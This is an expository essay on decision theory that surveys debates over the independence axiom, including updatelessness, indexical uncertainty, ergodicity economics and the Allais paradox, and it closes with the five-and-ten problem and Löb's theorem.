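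- With Boston as the alternative, Alice's is 0.40 and Bob's is 0.84. The product is about 0.34.

The chance of California is so good for Bob that it seems fair to let Alice have her way otherwise, so they plan to go to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job. This plan violates independence. If Bob doesn't get the job, someone could offer to let them switch to Boston for a penny, and a couple who ignored the earlier chance of California would accept. Alice and Bob refuse because they are updateless. Garrabrant thinks a single person could reasonably treat her own conflicting desires the same way.

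Bob has lost the job and has to live in Atlanta, and his consolation is that he might have got it. If he and Alice made a deal beforehand, he has a good reason to keep it. Without a deal, this is a harder case for updatelessness than counterfactual mugging, because living in Atlanta doesn't improve anything in the branch where they go to California. The couple's choice then makes sense only if they care about fairness across possibilities for its own sake. A reader of *On The Independence Axiom* recommends Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality*, which compares choosing among possible futures to distributing goods among people, where we may prefer a more equal distribution to the one with the largest total.

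Geometric rationality also requires more information than expected utility theory does. Adding 1 to Bob's utilities wouldn't change the choices of an expected-utility maximizer. Here it would make the product 0.66 for Atlanta and 0.48 for Boston, so the couple would choose Atlanta even without the chance of California. Halving his new utilities to bring them back between 0 and 1 wouldn't change that choice. The theory therefore needs a meaningful zero for each utility function, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide.

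### Not knowing which one you are

Dai had doubted independence for another reason in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a 2009 forum post. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or who you are in the world. Dai thought independence makes sense when the probabilities in a lottery are about the state of the world, but doesn't seem to when they are about your place in it.

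Suppose a woman wakes up and learns that someone copied her during the night. There are now two of her, in identical rooms, and neither knows whether she is in room 1 or room 2. If there were only one of her, she would rather look after her sick mother than travel. But she knows that the woman in room 2 will look after their mother, and she has to say what the woman in room 1 should do. She chooses travel, because their mother will already have someone with her.

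She thinks she is equally likely to be in either room. So she prefers home to travel, but prefers an even chance of travel or home to being home for certain, which violates independence. If there were only one woman and a coin toss decided whether she traveled or stayed home, her choice would be odd, because her mother might be left alone. But with two women, both results happen, and the value of one depends on the other.

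We can avoid the violation by treating what happens to both women as a single outcome. But then she isn't choosing between lotteries, so independence no longer applies to her choice.

Some apparent violations of independence have a simpler explanation. In a game like one from the replies to Dai's post, a player has to press a button twice, and she can't remember the first press when she makes the second. The red button pays $2 each time it works. The blue button pays $3, but only the first time it works. Each press works with probability *p*. If *p* is 1/2, the red button earns her an average of $2 and the blue one $2.25. If *p* is 0.9, they earn her $3.60 and $2.97. Her preference between the buttons reverses as *p* grows, although she always prefers $3 to $2. This doesn't violate independence, because the blue button may have already paid when she presses it, so a press doesn't simply give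 her $3 with probability *p*.

Nesov suggested in reply to Dai that the problem extends beyond indexical uncertainty and can arise whenever what an agent wants in one branch depends on what happens in another.

### Should we drop the axiom?

Kendiukhov compares independence to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians tried for two thousand years to derive that postulate from the others, then found that geometry is consistent without it. He argues that decision theory should likewise give up independence.

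One of his models is ergodicity economics, an approach developed by the physicist Ole Peters and others, in which agents try to maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Suppose a coin toss adds 50% to whatever you stake on heads and takes away 40% on tails, and you start with $100. These are the results after 100 tosses:

| Strategy | Average over all players | Typical player (median) |
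|---|---|---|
| Stake everything each time | $13,150 | $0.52 |
| Stake a quarter each time | $346 | $186 |

Staking everything gives the highest average, but nearly all of the money goes to a few very lucky players. Staking a quarter gives the fastest long-run growth, and an agent that values the logarithm of its wealth would also stake a quarter. According to Kendiukhov, an agent that maximizes growth acts as if it had logarithmic utility when its bets multiply its wealth, but as if it valued each dollar equally when they add or subtract fixed sums. He says this agent violates independence because its utility function changes with the kind of bet.

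A critic replied that an agent with logarithmic utility satisfies independence and would behave similarly in both settings. It treats each dollar almost equally when bets are small compared with its wealth. When bets are large, ignoring risk could ruin the agent and would therefore be a poor way to maximize growth. Kendiukhov answered that the two agents still differ for bets of fixed sums, and would differ more if wealth changed in more unusual ways. Another reader thought the theory violates completeness instead, because it can't compare a bet that multiplies wealth with one that adds a fixed sum.

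One of Kendiukhov's critics pointed out that his argument needs a case where an agent sticks to its plan even though it would choose differently if it reconsidered halfway. The coin example doesn't provide one. Someone who values each dollar equally will stake everything, and someone with logarithmic utility will stake a quarter, but both satisfy independence throughout. The same critic accepted Kendiukhov's logical point about resolute choice, which doesn't depend on this example.

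The critic also asked why anyone who worries about money pumps would ignore what is still possible. Falling for a money pump and ignoring what is still possible both lead an agent to choose something it likes less than another available option. The objection is reasonable against the woman who refuses a million dollars, but less convincing against someone who pays the predictor, since people with that policy end up richer on average.

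Kendiukhov considers the usual choices in Allais's puzzle rational. Thornley gave the common defence that disappointment changes the outcome, so the choices may not violate independence. Another reader suggested a way to tell the two explanations apart. The money would go to a charity, and the person choosing would never find out how much it received. She couldn't be disappointed by the result, so if she still made the usual choices, she would probably be violating independence. One person said he would still make them. Nobody in the discussion knew of a study that had tried this.

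Steven Byrnes asked whether AI systems that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources in a market full of different kinds of agents. A coherence argument based on competition would need this to be true. One answer was that it depends on how we measure success. In the coin game, players who stake everything have far more money on average, but a typical player who stakes a quarter of their money is far richer than a typical player who stakes everything. Measuring success by average wealth therefore favors the strategy that maximizes average wealth.

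### The five-and-ten problem

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's way of deciding affects what it gets because someone else predicts it. An agent can also run into trouble by reasoning about itself. Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It knows its own code and the code of the world it is in, and wants as much money as possible. It looks for a proof of this statement:

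S: If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0.

If it finds a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. S seems obviously false, so this looks safe. But the program will take the $5, for the following reason:

1. Suppose there is a proof of S. Then the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. If the program takes the $5, S is true. It gets $5, as the first half of S requires. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in logic.
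3. So if there is a proof of S, S is true. The program can prove this much by examining its own code.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", it can also prove S.
5. So there is a proof of S. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

All of the program's beliefs are true, including S. False conditions could also have misled Slepnev's agent, but only if it first learned what it was going to do. Here, the program avoids an action because of something it proves about that action.

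One remedy is to have the program first look for proofs that it won't take a particular bill, and to take that bill at once if it finds one. People who study such programs call this playing chicken with the universe. If the program proved that it wouldn't take the $10, it would take the $10, so it can't prove this as long as its reasoning is consistent. A proof of S would lead in a few more steps to a proof that the program won't take the $10, because the world's code gives $10 to anyone who takes that bill. The program therefore can't prove S either, if it searches far enough for proofs about its own choice.

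The original program's preferences were coherent. It always preferred $10 to $5, and its utility function could be the number of dollars it gets. Savage's theory assumes that each act has a definite outcome in each state, whether or not the agent chooses that act. The program had to work out what would happen if it took the $10, but it had proved only a statement that was true because it took the $5.
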